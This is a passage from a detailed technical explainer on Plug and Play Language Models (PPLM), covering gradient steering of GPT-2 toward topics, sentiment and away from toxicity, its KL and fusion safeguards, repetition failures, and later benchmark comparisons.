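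Adding two lists in this way has a different effect from merging them into one. Suppose political words have a total probability of 0.09 and space words 0.01. With a merged list, the political words together receive an upward push of 0.81 and the space words only 0.09, so the gradient mostly promotes politics. With separate lists, the gradient is (q₁ − p) + (q₂ − p), and the pushes are 0.82 and 0.98, which slightly favors the rarer topic.

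A single token can't satisfy two lists that share no words. The sum log P₁ + log P₂ is highest when each list has half of the probability, so the model can at best alternate between the topics over a passage.

Dathathri and colleagues describe attribute models with different strengths as a set of "control knobs", which amounts to multiplying each log score by its own weight. The published code has no such weights. It accepts any number of word lists and at most one discriminator, adds their scores, and applies one step size to the total.

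The evidence for combining three or four attributes is a handful of sample texts. One, steered towards winter, politics, kitchens and positive sentiment, opens with Vladimir Putin signing legislation on oil companies and then praises frozen food until the end. Another, steered towards space, law, science and negative sentiment, discusses whether the universe is infinite. It doesn't discuss law, though it uses "argument" and "will", which are both on the legal word list.

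### Moving away from an attribute

For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on data from Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge and reversed the update, moving the cache against the gradient of log p(toxic|x). This greatly reduced toxic output after prompts designed to provoke it.

With only two classes, moving away from "toxic" is the same as moving towards "not toxic". If f is the probability of toxicity, the gradient of log f is ∇f/f and the gradient of log(1 − f) is −∇f/(1 − f). These gradients point in opposite directions, and their lengths do not matter when γ = 1. The equivalence fails with five sentiment classes, because a text can become less "very negative" by becoming neutral.

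Reversing the sign of the step size in Uber's code would also reverse the KL penalty, which is part of the same gradient, and so reward departures from the original model. Choosing the non-toxic class as the target avoids this problem. Being able to choose the target also makes misuse easy, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge, because targeting the toxic class produces more toxic text.

### What a discriminator requires

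The score must be differentiable with respect to the next-word probabilities. This rules out human ratings, programs that count syllables, and online services that return only a number. Later methods can use such black-box scorers.

A discriminator must also take the hidden states of the language model it steers as input, so Uber's code loads the model that the chosen discriminator was trained with and ignores any other choice by the user. One user's extended copy of the code lists separate classifiers for the medium and large versions of DialoGPT, a dialogue model, although both detect whether a reply is soothing. The medium model's hidden states have 1,024 numbers and the large model's have 1,280. Even if the sizes matched, a classifier trained on one model would not work on the other, because separately trained models arrange their states differently. A word list is easier to move to another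 model, since it needs only that model's vocabulary.

Even with the right model, the states may not match those from training. A comment in the published code is a reminder to check whether both sets of states went through the same normalisation.

The classifier also learned from whole sentences, whereas PPLM applies it to text that usually stops mid-sentence. Stanford's handout gives the example "They said it would be great; they were wrong", in which Stanford's sentiment model rates "great" as very positive and the complete sentence as negative. The sentence would suit a user who wants negative text, but a classifier given only the first six words is likely to steer away from "great". The treebank also has labels for phrases within each sentence, which might have helped, but the PPLM paper describes training on sentences.

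Film reviews are also a narrow source of training data. Dathathri and colleagues point out that the classifier still gave useful gradients for prompts such as "The potato" and "The country", which they take as support for the method's generality. But traces of the reviews may show in the output. Steered towards positive sentiment, the model continues "The food is awful" with "the music, the story and the magic", and the rest of the passage praises a rock musical.

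## Step size, the KL penalty and repetitive text

An attribute model scores a text only for the attribute. A science word list gives its highest possible score, log P = 0, when the next word is certain to come from the list, so a passage that repeats "experiment" forever gets a perfect score. Similarly, the sentiment classifier was trained to tell the tone of sentences from film reviews and was not trained to penalize gibberish. In terms of Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(a|x) accounts for only the first factor in p(a|x)·p(x).

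Dathathri and colleagues warn that steering by this gradient alone quickly leads to "adversarial or fooling examples". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a neural network misclassify it. To alter an image, the attacker follows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the pixels. Each pixel changes too little for a person to notice, but the changes all move the score in the same direction, so their effects add up. PPLM changes the numbers in the cache in the same way. But these changes affect the score only through the next-word probabilities, so if they are too large, the reader sees words that do not belong.

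PPLM has two safeguards that keep the text likely under the original language model, p(x). The KL penalty acts on the cache during the updates, and geometric mean fusion acts on the probabilities just before sampling. According to *Taming the Beast* (2021), a thesis on steering chatbots, the penalty is meant to keep the text fluent and fusion is meant to avoid adversarial text.

### The KL penalty

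With the penalty included, each update follows the gradient of

J(ΔH) = log p(a | H + ΔH) − λ · KL(p̃ ‖ p), with λ = 0.01

Here p̃ and p are the steered and original next-word distributions. The program adds the two terms and takes a single step, although the PPLM paper illustrates them as separate moves, one towards the attribute and one back towards likely text.

The KL penalty is smallest when the program draws words in the same proportions as the original model, improbable words included. The paper describes this term as ascending log p(x), which is not quite accurate. A reward for log p(x) itself would favour the most probable word at every step, and always choosing that word tends to produce loops.

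Its derivative with respect to the logit z(j) of word j is

∂KL/∂z(j) = p̃(j) · [ log( p̃(j) / p(j) ) − KL ]

When the two distributions agree, every ratio p̃(j)/p(j) is 1, so its logarithm and the divergence are both zero, which makes the derivative zero. The penalty therefore has no effect on the first update of a passage, which starts from an unmodified cache with ΔH = 0. It takes effect from the second update on, once the distributions differ. For later tokens, it can act from the first update because the cache already contains the perturbations made for earlier tokens.

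Even then, the KL penalty has little effect. In the two-value example, one update raised the probability of "lab" from 0.155 to 0.286. This increased the attribute score by 0.610, while the divergence from the original distribution was 0.063, which gives a penalty of only 0.0006 after multiplying by λ. In the next update, the attribute score raises the logit of "lab" with a gradient of 0.714, and the penalty lowers it with a gradient of 0.0016.

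Bayes' rule offers a standard for judging the weight. Suppose the program could set the next-word distribution freely and maximise the average of log p(a|x) minus λ times the divergence. The best distribution would be proportional to

p(x) · p(a|x)^(1/λ)

With λ = 1 this is exactly Bayes' rule. With λ = 0.01 the exponent is 100. If two words are equally likely under the original model, and the classifier gives the resulting texts a 90 and an 80 percent probability of being positive, the first word becomes about 130,000 times as likely as the second. PPLM stops long before it reaches such a distribution because it makes only a few small updates; the penalty alone would not keep it from getting almost that far.

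Results on other data fit this calculation. Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021), in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, applied PPLM to a booking assistant's replies and found that a larger λ improved fluency but mattered less than the step size or the fusion exponent. For discriminators, the penalty is further limited because, with γ = 1, the program rescales the combined gradient to a fixed length. The penalty can therefore change the direction of a step but cannot shorten it.

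### Geometric mean fusion

After the last update, the program draws the next word from a blend of the steered and the original distribution:

p_fused(w) = p̃(w)^g · p(w)^(1−g) / β

The exponent g (γ_gm in the paper) sets the weight of the steered distribution, and β scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The program uses only the steered distribution when g = 1 and only the original when g = 0. Dathathri and colleagues recommend values of g from 0.8 to 0.95.

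Fusion reverses part of the change made by steering. For example, suppose a vocabulary has two words, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the steered model gives 0.5 each. With g = 0.9, the first word gets 0.5^0.9 · 0.1^0.1 = 0.426 and the second 0.5^0.9 · 0.9^0.1 = 0.530. Dividing by their sum, 0.956, gives probabilities of 0.445 and 0.555. With g = 0.8, the first word's probability is 0.392.

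With g = 0.9, an ordinary weighted average would give the first word a probability of 0.46, which is not very different. The gap is larger when the original model gives a word zero probability. If p(w) = 0, the product is zero whatever the steered model's probability, so the word stays ruled out. The ordinary average would give that word 0.45 if its steered probability were 0.5.

But a softmax never outputs an exact zero, and the veto weakens quickly for words that are very improbable but not impossible. For the same two-word vocabulary, the table shows the fused probability of a word that steering has raised to 0.5.

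| Original probability | g = 0.8 | g = 0.9 | g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.392 | 0.445 | 0.473 |
| 0.0001 | 0.137 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.240 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At g = 0.95, the setting for sentiment, a word that the original model would use once in ten billion draws can still come up almost a quarter of the time. Fusion at these exponents softens strong steering but does not prevent its worst effects. It also does not change the cache, so it influences later words only through the word drawn.

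### Turning up the step size

To show the effect of the step size α, Dathathri and colleagues used the science list to generate a passage from "The potato" at each of nine values, keeping the other settings fixed. The passages at 0.0001 and 0.001 open with the same false statement, that the potato belongs to the carrot family, and then discuss nutrition and cooking. The passage at 0.005 is still about food.

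The passage becomes scientific at 0.01, with researchers from Johns Hopkins University reporting that genetically modified potatoes are harmful. Its only word from the science list is "fact", in the phrase "In fact", and the topic comes through in words that are not on the list, such as "researchers" and "study". At 0.02 the text describes a paper about a potato gene, and at 0.03 a German research team investigates potato cells. Steering changes the topic of the text but does not help make it true, and at 0.04 the passage is fluent nonsense about physics, in which the potato has a structure called an electron spin resonance (in reality a measurement technique).

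At a step size of 0.05, the output is a recommendation of potato chips as a treat to enjoy in a "laboratory experiment", a question about whether they are safe, and then the word "experiment" repeated until the text ends. At 0.1, the repetition starts at the eighth word.

One passage per value of α is too few to locate the threshold precisely. To illustrate a remedy, the paper also includes two other passages generated from the same prompt and list with α = 0.03. Both collapse into repetition, one of "experiment" and the other of "science". The safe range therefore varies between passages, even with the same prompt, so a user who finds a good step size on a few samples may still get repetitive text on the next.

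### How a loop locks in

Fluent text turns into a loop abruptly because repetition reinforces itself. Once "experiment" has appeared, GPT-2 tends to give it a higher probability, and the word-list gradient raises that probability further. If the program samples the word again, both effects grow, and the earlier perturbations remain in the cache.

Part of this cycle occurs even without steering. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia articles, fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times, and measured the probability it assigned to each repetition. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens. The average probability then rose with each further repetition until it reached a ceiling. This happened even with strings of random tokens, though the probability rose faster for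 ordinary sentences, which started out more probable. People rarely repeat sentences this way, and back-to-back repetitions make up only about 0.02 percent of the sentences in the Wikipedia data.

The experiment concerned whole sentences, which Xu and colleagues found unsteered models are more prone to repeat than single words. They also studied programs that always pick the most probable word, whereas PPLM draws at random from the top ten. Steering probably explains why PPLM still repeats single words. It first pushes the model towards one word, and it can make that word so probable that random draws rarely pick another. If a word has probability 0.8 at every draw, the chance of drawing it 50 times in a row is about 1 in 70,000. With probability 0.99, the chance is 61 percent.

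The KL penalty and fusion do little to correct the repetition at this stage. Both safeguards compare the steered distribution with p, which the unmodified model computes from the text written so far. After "experiment experiment experiment", the unmodified model also gives a high probability to another "experiment", so the two distributions largely agree.

Much newer models still fall into repetitive loops. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes loops in models of many sizes as self-reinforcing and hard to escape, and its remedy intervenes in the key-value cache, which PPLM also modifies. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that in models that write long chains of reasoning, attention to earlier copies of certain tokens rises sharply just before the model starts to repeat a statement. Researchers disagree about the cause. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About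 Repetition* (2026), some trace it to repetition in the training text and others to copying circuits inside the trained network, though there is evidence that the first affects the second. PPLM's loops are easier to explain because they consist of the words that its updates promote.

### The remedies and what they give up

The simplest remedy is a smaller step, but this also weakens the topic, and for some prompts it weakens it too much. When Dathathri and colleagues combined prompts such as "The lake" with remote topics such as politics, they had to raise α from 0.01 to 0.02 or 0.03 to get enough control. Some of the resulting passages begin to degrade. The one about a lake and politics turns into a description of a house in Toronto and ends in a string of "property", "tax" and "assessed". For such prompts, only a narrow range of step sizes steers the text noticeably without ruining it.

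Another option is to steer only the beginning of the text. One of the two passages that collapsed at 0.03 did so after the words "A potato chip experiment, or". When Dathathri and colleagues repeated the run but stopped the updates after 20 tokens, the text was the same up to that point and then defined a "chip experiment" as a measure of how easily food turns into a drug. This makes little sense, but it consists of sentences and stays on topic because the earlier words and the perturbed cache still influence what follows. The drawback is that if a long text drifts off topic later, there are no more updates to correct it. Stopping at a fixed point is also crude, and later versions of the method let the strength vary with the position in the text.

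With the five-token window for word lists, PPLM can no longer keep reinterpreting older parts of the text. This matters less for a topic than for an attribute that depends on the whole passage. Dathathri and colleagues publish no measurements of how much the window improves fluency.

The last remedy leaves generation unchanged and discards repetitive passages afterward. The program calculates Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 for each finished passage and discards it if their mean is below a threshold τ, which is 0.85 for word lists and 0.9 for sentiment. A passage of 50 identical words has a mean of about 0.02, so the filter catches complete collapse. Shorter loops can get through. For example, a passage might start with 45 words, 36 of them different, with no repeated pair of adjacent words, and then end with "experiment" five times in a row. Its scores would be 0.74, 0.94 and 0.96, and their mean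 of 0.88 would pass the threshold for word lists but not the one for sentiment.

The filter also rejects some good writing, since a refrain or a list of similar items lowers the scores. Dist-1 falls as a text grows, because common words such as "the" recur, so a threshold that suits 50 words may be too strict for 500. The main problem is that filtering wastes computation, because the program has to generate every discarded passage in full, with all the updates, before it can measure the repetition.

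### The published settings

The PPLM paper lists the following settings for its main experiments. The KL weight is 0.01 in all of them.

| Task | Updates per token (m) | Step size (α) | Norm exponent (γ) | Fusion exponent (g) | Dist threshold (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 3 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.9 (religion: 0.8) | 0.85 |
| Sentiment | 10 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Detoxification | 10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.9 | none |

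With γ = 1, the updates for one token can move a layer's cache by up to mα, which is 0.3 for sentiment and 0.2 for detoxification. Sentiment thus has the strongest steering and the weakest fusion. It also has the strictest filter: for word lists and sentiment, the program writes passages in batches of ten, and it keeps the three highest-scoring passages with a word list but only the best one with the sentiment classifier. Detoxification uses a single passage without selection, so its results show the effect of the updates and fusion alone.

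In the instructions for their code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues suggest several ways to fix repetitive text such as "science science experiment experiment". Users can reduce the step size, raise the KL weight, lower the fusion exponent, or stop the updates early, for example after 30 tokens. Because the KL penalty is so small at a weight of 0.01, users would probably have to raise that weight a great deal.

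The same instructions warn against copying the paper's settings without care. The GPT-2 copy and discriminator in the code's main folder are not the ones used in the experiments, and their best settings differ from the paper's by "roughly" a factor of five. The example commands differ by less than that. For the military list, the command uses α = 0.03 instead of 0.01 and a fusion exponent of 0.99, which almost removes the effect of fusion. In the two-word case above, it would leave the first word at 0.495 out of a possible 0.5. Researchers who used the main folder with the paper's settings would therefore have tested a badly tuned version of the method.

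Moving to another task can upset the balance even more, as it did in Tsai and colleagues' booking assistant. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on replies with placeholders for details such as a restaurant's name and city. They then steered it towards positive sentiment and printed one reply for each of twelve combinations of settings. With a fusion exponent of 0.1, all the replies were correct sentences, even at a step size of 1, but they differed only in whether they used "nice" or "good". With an exponent of 0.5 and a step size of 1, the assistant recommended the word fragment "mathemat". With an exponent of 0.9, which is within the range that the PPLM paper recommends, the reply consisted of "there is" and repetitions of a placeholder that was not in the request.

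That last failure occurred at a step size of 0.01 and a KL weight of 1, a hundred times the value in the PPLM paper. The step sizes may not be comparable, because Tsai and colleagues write the update without dividing by the gradient norm. Their task is also stricter than free writing, since a reply that strays from the restaurant is wrong even if it reads well. Tsai and colleagues could tune PPLM to produce acceptable replies, but settings that made more of the replies positive also caused many more errors in the details.

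## How well PPLM controlled text in experiments

Dathathri and colleagues tested how often the published settings work by generating passages and asking nine annotators to judge them. The word-list test covered seven topics: science, politics, religion, law, computers, space and the military. For each topic, the program continued 20 stock essay openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", three times each, giving 420 passages for every variant of the method. The sentiment test had two targets, very positive and very negative. For each target, the program continued 15 openings, such as "The chicken" and "The last time", three times each, giving 90 passages per variant.

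The experiments compare four variants to separate the effect of the gradient updates from the effect of choosing among several samples. B samples once from unmodified GPT-2. BR samples ten passages from unmodified GPT-2 and selects one using the repetition filter and the attribute model's score (reranking). BC applies the gradient updates and samples once. BCR applies the updates and reranks.

Annotators saw two passages from different variants side by side, in random order and without labels. They picked the one that better matched the topic or sentiment, or answered "both" or "neither". Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Annotators also rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5. Comparing the four variants took 7,560 judgements for topics and 1,620 for sentiment.

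| Variant | On topic (%) | Fluency, topics | Right sentiment (%) | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 11.1 | 3.60 | 19.3 | 3.54 |
| BR | 15.8 | 3.68 | 41.5 | 3.65 |
| BC | 46.9 | 3.39 | 39.6 | 2.79 |
| BCR | 51.7 | 3.52 | 73.7 | 3.29 |

Annotators judged passages in pairs, so a method's percentage depends partly on which method it was compared with. When BCR's sentiment passages were paired with those of weighted decoding, 61.1 percent succeeded, compared with 73.7 percent in the other round, although both rounds covered the same openings and sentiments. The fluency score of BCR's topic passages also varied, from 3.52 in one round to 3.87 in another. Small differences between figures from separate rounds therefore mean little. Within a round, chance alone can move a topic percentage by about 5 points in either direction and a sentiment percentage by about 10.

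### Topics

For topics, the gradient updates did nearly all the work. They raised the share of on-topic passages from 11.1 to 46.9 percent and cost about 0.2 points of fluency, whereas reranking alone raised it only to 15.8 percent. (In their discussion, Dathathri and colleagues give 15.8 percent for B and 11.1 for BR. This is a slip, since their table and the gain of 4.7 points that they credit to reranking both require the opposite.)

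Reranking can only choose among the passages it has, and GPT-2 seldom writes about space or the military without steering. But this can't fully explain the result. Given how often the seven topics came up in B, a perfect ranking that picked three passages out of ten would have averaged about 34 percent, if all openings suited a topic equally well. The word lists are also a poor measure of topic. The religion list, for example, includes "issue", "role" and "relationship", so a passage can score well on it without mentioning religion.

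The results varied widely between topics. BCR reached 69.4 percent for politics, 64.4 for computers and 61.7 for science, but only 27.2 for the military. Unmodified GPT-2 also wrote most often about politics and science, in 20 and 24 percent of its passages respectively.

Two of the per-topic figures for BC, which uses the updates alone, must be wrong. The table gives 4.7 percent for space and 5.8 percent for computers, but the two would have to add up to about 102.5 for the seven topics to average 46.9. Each figure is probably missing a digit; 44.7 and 57.8, for example, would fit. With the printed figures, BC would average 33.8 percent, slightly below weighted decoding, and the paper's claim that the updates alone beat weighted decoding would be false.

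Of the passages produced by weighted decoding, 35.7 percent were on topic, against 47.8 percent for BCR in the same round. This comparison favours PPLM, because BCR kept the best three of ten passages and Dathathri and colleagues describe no such selection for weighted decoding. The result also depends on the topic. Weighted decoding did better than BCR on law (63.3 percent against 40.6) and much worse on space (10 percent against 45), though these BCR figures come from the other round. A few legal words may be enough to make a passage sound legal, while the word "space" is just as likely to appear in a text about something else, such as parking.

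The comparison with CTRL, the model trained with control codes, covered the five topics that have a code. CTRL wrote one passage per opening, because its near-greedy sampling gives little variety. Of its 100 passages, 50 percent were on topic, compared with 56 percent for BCR, and the two were almost equally fluent. CTRL's results varied widely by topic. All 20 of its passages for religion were on topic (the code was "Christianity"), but only 5 of the 20 for law were. With the help of ten attempts per opening, PPLM therefore did about as well as a model more than four times as large.

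### Steering by prompt and by word list

The original test is fairly easy because openings such as "In summary" can lead to any topic. The PPLM paper's potato example, which steers the text toward military topics, is harder. Researchers in the ICLR Blog Track tried to reproduce it and got weak results from the original notebook, then similar results from Uber's separately published code. Tuning the settings in Uber's code made the text more military, but it still had far fewer military words than the paper's example. Even in the notebook's own sample output, only two of the three texts contained military words, and those two made little sense.

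The same researchers tested whether a word list or the prompt does more to determine what GPT-2 writes. They first tried to generate questions. With no prompt and a list containing a question mark and words such as "what" and "why", PPLM produced no questions. With the prompt "What" and a list containing only the question mark, it produced good ones, although some lacked the question mark. The first attempt failed because the word-list score can make "why" more probable at every position, but cannot specify that the word belongs at the beginning of a sentence and the question mark at the end.

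Another experiment tested ways to generate text about machine learning. With a list of 50 words from a machine-learning glossary and no prompt, the model produced text that was vaguely technical but not about machine learning. With the prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset." and no list, it produced text about machine learning. Combining the list with the prompt "How" produced general questions, and adding a sentence about the Iris dataset before "How" produced questions about machine learning.

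ICLR Blog Track concludes that the prompt matters more than the list. This is plausible for a narrow subject, but the evidence consists of selected good and bad samples. The experiment also lacks a run with the full machine-learning prompt and "How" but no list, so it doesn't show whether the list contributed anything to the best questions. A prompt also can't always substitute for steering. For example, a user who wants a review to start with "The food is awful" and then turn cheerful can't change the opening.

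Part of the problem with the glossary list was that PPLM concentrated on "feature" and "dataset", the most common words in it. To check this, the researchers tried a list of four words, "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the text was about sport, as the gradient of the word-list score predicts. Their remedy is to give each word a weight v:

log p(a|x) = log( Σ v(i)·p(w(i)) )

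A word's share of the upward push is then proportional to v(i)·p(w(i)) instead of p(w(i)). In the earlier example, where "research" had a probability of 0.080 and "telescope" 0.005, a weight of 16 for "telescope" would give both words the same push. When the rarer words in the four-word list had higher weights, the text moved from sport towards technical subjects. The drawback is that the weights override the unweighted score's tendency to favour the listed word that best fits the sentence.

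Their last experiment used word lists to make text simpler. They steered towards the 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 most common English words, generated five texts for each of 25 openings and kept the one with the best score. The 1,000-word list raised the share of words from that list from 61 to 79 percent, but the texts were not clearly easier to read. They were slightly easier than unsteered text by two standard readability formulas, Flesch and Coleman–Liau, and slightly harder by two others, Gunning–Fog and the Automated Readability Index. This is probably because steering shortened the words but not the sentences. PPLM improved the score as intended, but the score was a poor measure of simple writing. With a large step size, PPLM even began sentences with lower-case letters, because the list had no capitalised words.

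### Sentiment and other classifier targets

For sentiment, reranking alone, which picks the best of ten passages from unmodified GPT-2, scored 41.5 percent, about the same as the 39.6 percent for gradient updates alone. Annotators also found the reranked passages much more fluent, rating them 3.65 against 2.79 for the steered ones, so reranking was the better choice for a user limited to one technique. Combining the two raised the sentiment score to 73.7 percent. Fluency was 3.29, higher than with gradient updates alone, probably because the combined method discards repetitive passages.

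The averages combine two quite different results. Dathathri and colleagues also tested a third target, clickbait, with 45 passages per variant.

| Target (% judged to match) | B | BR | BC | BCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 34.8 | 54.8 | 37.8 | 72.6 |
| Very positive | 3.7 | 28.1 | 41.5 | 74.8 |
| Clickbait | 36.3 | 48.9 | 33.3 | 60.7 |

GPT-2 rarely wrote very positive passages by itself, and the updates increased them more than reranking did, as with topics. Negative passages and clickbait were already common. For these, the updates alone made no measurable difference, while reranking added 20 points for negative passages and 13 for clickbait. The benefit of the updates therefore depends more on how often the language model produces the attribute unaided than on whether the attribute model is a word list or a classifier.

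Surprisingly, BC was no better than B for negative text and clickbait, even though BCR was clearly better than BR. The updates may make the results more uneven, so that some passages match the target strongly and others become incoherent. The average would then show no gain, but selection would keep the good passages. The paper does not test this explanation.

PPLM controlled sentiment nearly as well as CTRL: 21 of its passages had the right sentiment, compared with 23 of CTRL's 30. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues had fine-tuned for positive text did far worse, with 13.3 percent of its passages having the right sentiment, compared with 84.4 percent for BCR. A more detailed table gives the fine-tuned model's figure as 26.7 percent. The low score is odd for a model trained for this purpose, and its average perplexity of 217 suggests that it worked poorly with these openings, so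 the result is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

Weighted decoding, which multiplies each candidate word's probability by the classifier's probability for the resulting text, reached 18.9 percent, about the same as unmodified GPT-2. Dathathri and colleagues call it a weak baseline. It is weak because adding one word barely changes the classifier's output, so every candidate's probability is multiplied by nearly the same number. PPLM avoids this problem by normalising the gradient.

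Independent researchers measured a smaller effect from the sentiment updates. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) proposed a rival method in *DExperts* and ran PPLM on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) for comparison. They retrained the classifier for this model and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 1,000 prompts. They did not rerank, so their test corresponds to BC.

On prompts that led GPT-2 to positive and negative text equally often, steering towards positive with PPLM raised the share of positive continuations from 50.0 to 52.7 percent, and steering towards negative lowered it to 39.1 percent. On prompts whose unsteered continuations were all negative, 8.7 percent of continuations were positive with PPLM. Average perplexity rose from 29 to 142 with positive steering and to 182 with negative steering. Liu and colleagues attribute these high averages to occasional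 texts with extremely high perplexity.

The settings may partly explain these results. Liu and colleagues searched for a good step size on only twenty prompts, for detoxification, and PPLM was too slow for them to repeat the search for sentiment. Their step size was 0.20, while the PPLM paper used 0.03 for sentiment on the smaller model. A smaller step might well have made the text more fluent, but it probably would not have steered the text more strongly. Other researchers do not retune PPLM at all. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025), a paper on a different kind of language model, included PPLM as a comparison method and kept the original settings.

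PPLM did worst when the text had to contain a particular fact. In *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022), the task was to write a sentence about a restaurant that included a given value, such as "Japanese" for the type of food. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 on 50,000 restaurant reviews, chose 200 targets and generated 50 sentences for each. PPLM included the exact value in 9.9 percent of them. FUDGE, a weighted decoding method whose classifier predicts from an unfinished sentence whether the complete one will meet the target, included the value in 69.9 percent using the same model, and its sentences were more fluent.

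*Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* conjectures that PPLM suits only broad attributes. The way PPLM works supports this, since its updates make related words more likely. That helps with a topic, but a sentence about Chinese food fails if the request was for Japanese food. The paper did not test PPLM on tasks such as producing a given sequence of nouns and verbs, because PPLM's classifier lacks information about position.

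### Toxic text

Dathathri and colleagues tested detoxification on adversarial triggers, strings of words that an earlier project had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. They generated 50 passages for each of ten triggers, and four volunteers marked each passage as toxic or not. PPLM reduced the number of toxic passages from 318 of 500 (63.6 percent) without steering to 23 of 500 (4.6 percent), and the rate fell steeply for every trigger.

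With 500 passages on each side, chance cannot explain such a drop, but it is less clear how much of it comes from steering against toxicity in particular. A trigger works because its exact wording produces certain activations inside GPT-2, and PPLM changes the stored keys and values of those words. Almost any strong steering might therefore stop the trigger from working. The paper reports no control that steers the same triggers towards an unrelated topic, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from steering in general.

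Results on ordinary prompts were much weaker. With three prompts that each consisted of the name of an ethnic or religious group, the number of toxic passages out of 50 went from 5 to 3, from 6 to 2 and from 4 to 5. None of these changes is statistically significant, nor is the drop in the total from 15 to 10 out of 150. Reliably detecting a drop from 10 to 5 percent would take more than 400 passages with PPLM and as many without it. Uber's blog post gave figures only for the triggers.

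*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) provided a much larger test, with 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, 22,000 of which are toxic. Perspective, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, scores each continuation, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. The main measure is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. Liu and colleagues later applied the same measure to 1,000 non-toxic prompts, and *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) applied it to 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic ones. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested PPLM on 10,000 prompts with DeepMind's own 1.4-billion-parameter model.

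| Comparison | Steered model | Prompts | Without PPLM | With PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RealToxicityPrompts* | GPT-2 medium | non-toxic | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| *RealToxicityPrompts* | GPT-2 medium | toxic | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | non-toxic | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | non-toxic | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | toxic | 0.87 | 0.76 |
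| *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* | GPT-2 | toxic | 0.70 | 0.66 |

PPLM looks best in *RealToxicityPrompts*, where it had the lowest scores of all the methods, but the conditions were unequal. Because PPLM was so slow, the researchers generated only ten continuations per prompt with it and 25 with everything else, and fewer attempts mean fewer chances of a toxic one. If all prompts carried the same risk, a probability of 0.17 over ten attempts would correspond to

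1 − (1 − 0.17)^(25/10) = 0.37

over 25. For toxic prompts, 0.49 would become 0.81, not far below the 0.88 of unsteered GPT-2. Since prompts differ in risk, the true correction is smaller, so the comparable figures lie somewhere between 0.17 and 0.37 and between 0.49 and 0.81. Further training on non-toxic text scored 0.23 and 0.59, so it may have been the better method.

The sampling also differed. PPLM drew from the ten most probable tokens, while the other methods used nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens that together have 90 percent of the probability. That set can contain hundreds of tokens, some of them offensive. Unsteered GPT-2 might also have been less toxic if it had drawn from only ten tokens. When Liu and colleagues gave all methods 25 attempts and nucleus sampling, PPLM's advantage disappeared, even though they ran it with ten times the step size used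 in the PPLM paper.

The test by Welbl and colleagues is probably the fairest to PPLM, because Dathathri was one of the researchers and they tuned the settings for their model. PPLM clearly helped on non-toxic prompts and helped less on toxic ones. A simple filter helped more, lowering the probabilities to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and 0.31 on toxic ones. It generated up to four continuations, stopped at the first that a separate classifier labeled harmless, and otherwise kept the least toxic. The filter's classifier was more powerful than PPLM's single layer, so the comparison is not purely between selection and gradients. Still, choosing among unsteered passages also beat steering in the original results for negative sentiment. Combining the filter with PPLM worked better than either alone, as it had for sentiment, and lowered the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.23.

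*Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) found another small effect on GPT-2 Large. On prompts from the same collection, PPLM lowered the toxicity score by 3.15, compared with 23.08 for the paper's own method. PPLM also made the text more repetitive. It had an advantage in this test because it could use the same classifier that did the final scoring.

### How far to trust the automatic scores

Nearly all the later comparisons rely on classifiers and perplexity, and the original experiments show how far these measures can differ from human judgement. A separate classifier trained on film reviews rated 77.8 percent of the texts from the fine-tuned GPT-2 as positive, while annotators rated 13.3 percent as positive. For unmodified GPT-2, the classifier found the intended sentiment in 52.2 percent of passages, and annotators found it in 19.3 percent. A classifier with only positive and negative labels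 must assign one of them to neutral text, so about half of that text counts as a success. This raises all the scores and narrows the gaps between methods. From B to BCR, the success rate rose by 27 points when measured by the classifier and by 54 when measured by annotators.

Perplexity did not reflect the largest loss of quality in the study by Dathathri and colleagues. Passages steered for sentiment without reranking had an average perplexity of 41.8, slightly better than the 42.1 of unmodified GPT-2, but their fluency rating was three quarters of a point lower.

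An ICLR Blog Track post tried 400 random settings, and the results supported the same conclusion. Larger step sizes (up to 0.1) and fusion exponents (up to 1), which strengthen steering, were associated with lower perplexity and more repetition. The apparent gain in fluency is therefore probably due to repetition.

Average perplexity can also mislead in the other direction, because a few bizarre texts can dominate it. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) tested systems on several attributes at once. PPLM had an average perplexity of 35.6, the second lowest of nine entries, while Falcon 40B, a far larger model that received only an instruction, had 12,328. The gap was much smaller on SLOR, a fluency score that uses log probabilities and corrects for text length and word frequency, where PPLM scored 12.66 and Falcon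 40B scored 11.25. PPLM's text was evidently fluent by both scores, but neither score measures whether the text had the requested attributes.

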